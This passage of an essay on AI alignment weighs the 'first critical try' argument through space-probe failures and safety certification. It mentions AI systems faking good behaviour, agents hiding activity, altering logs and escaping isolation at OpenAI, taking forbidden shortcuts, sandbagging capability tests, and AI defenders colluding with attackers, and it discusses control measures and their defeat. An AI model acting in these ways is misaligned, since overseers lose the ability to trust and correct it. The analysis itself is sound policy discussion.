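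Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with space probes, which engineers cannot retrieve after launch. NASA could update the Viking 1 lander's software by radio, but in November 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. NASA permanently lost contact with the lander and so could not correct the mistake. In 1993 NASA lost the $813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess was that propellant vapours had leaked into its fuel lines over 11 months in weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Ground tests could not reproduce those 11 months exactly.

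He argues that the same gap is unavoidable with AI. Any experiment that people can survive involves a system too weak to kill them, and the system will know this if it reasons correctly. Its good behaviour may therefore be little evidence of what a stronger system would do, just as lending somebody ten dollars is a poor test of whether they would steal a billion. It also doesn't help that most failures along the way are survivable, because a fatal one would leave no chance to try again. He compares this to France, which could learn from many lost skirmishes with Germany but could lose the war only once.

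Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can study small-scale versions of alignment failures, and he expects developers to train gradually more capable systems. Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that many problems would be hard to study because they would appear only in systems already able to fake good behaviour. Christiano replied that researchers can study faking itself in advance. The other problems matter only if researchers solve faking, and they could then go on to study those problems.

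Carlsmith adds that how alarming a critical try is depends on how probable failure is, and on whether people can learn enough from safer situations to make it improbable. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely.

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky agrees that earlier experience helps, and says that NASA's knowledge brought Mars Observer so close to success. The dispute is therefore about how much evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones. Successes on earlier models are weak evidence about the next model unless it resembles them. Yudkowsky denies that it would, while Christiano expects small steps to keep the differences manageable.

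Yudkowsky's own example, the Viking 1 Mars landing, is evidence for both sides. NASA had never landed on Mars before, yet Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years, so engineers can sometimes extrapolate correctly to a situation they have never faced. But NASA's engineers understood the physics of landing far better than anyone understands AI models.

Until a system is capable of irretrievable harm, developers can still correct errors as airplane makers do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described a proposal for something like an accident inquiry. Investigators would ask whether particular training had produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR's own inquiry was narrower. Its team spent six days at OpenAI by invitation, and OpenAI set the dates the team could examine and could remove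 non-public information from the report. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted neutral investigators to have access like the NTSB's, by law if necessary.

Better inquiries would not help with failures that nobody notices. Cotra thinks that agents trying to fool people could have hidden their activity much better, and doubts that there will be another warning as clear before it is too late. Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so product failures will not force them to solve it in time. An aircraft maker knows the date of the first flight, but Carlsmith points out that people will not necessarily know when the first critical try is happening.

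### Cases that certifiers handle without a probability

A third view is that the older regimes already divide risks into those judged by probability and those that are not. Certifiers assess sabotage, crew error, evacuation and software mistakes without assigning them probabilities. If alignment belongs with those cases, comparing it with pumps and valves is misleading.

Sabotage is the closest match for an AI system that hides its aims and waits for a chance to act on them. Like a saboteur, a capable AI system might defeat two backups at once. A nuclear plant can guard against saboteurs by screening its staff, locking its doors and planning for attackers with human abilities. But with AI, the possible saboteur is the product itself, and its abilities may grow with every release.

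Crew error is a better match for everyday misalignment, such as an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut to finish a task. Pilots and AI agents both face situations that nobody specified in advance. But regulators have decades of experience with how pilots behave, whereas developers replace their models every few months. Evacuation resembles alignment because it involves too many scenarios to count, and software does because its rarest faults do not show up in tests of any practical length.

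For some of these cases, certifiers prescribe features such as emergency lighting. Regulators could similarly require an AI developer to isolate its systems, log their activity and keep a way to shut them down. Unlike a cabin fire, however, an AI system may try to defeat its safeguards. In July, OpenAI's isolation failed and agents altered some of the logs. Developers would have to design these features to withstand the systems they contain, much as prison security must withstand inmates.

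Process assurance carries over less well to AI alignment. The aviation standard has developers trace their code to requirements, and nobody has written alignment requirements in enough detail for that. The written predictions and dissents in OpenAI's September guidelines should catch careless mistakes. But the aviation process is backed by decades of flight experience, and no alignment process can build a comparable record on systems whose first serious failure would be irrecoverable.

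Limiting exposure is the most promising substitute. Certifiers often restrict how much depends on something they cannot assess, as the draft standard for machine learning in aircraft does. For AI, the equivalent is ensuring that no system could do irretrievable harm even if it were misaligned. Carlsmith recommends aiming for this with any single agent. Developers would then have to show what a system can do, which is easier to test than what it would choose to do. However, a model might deliberately underperform on capability tests.

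He is less confident that people could maintain such a limit once many highly capable agents are at work. Defending against a superintelligent AI hacker might take a superintelligent AI defender, and people would then be relying on the defenders not to join the attackers. Somebody would also have to enforce the limit, and AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much to entrust to their systems.
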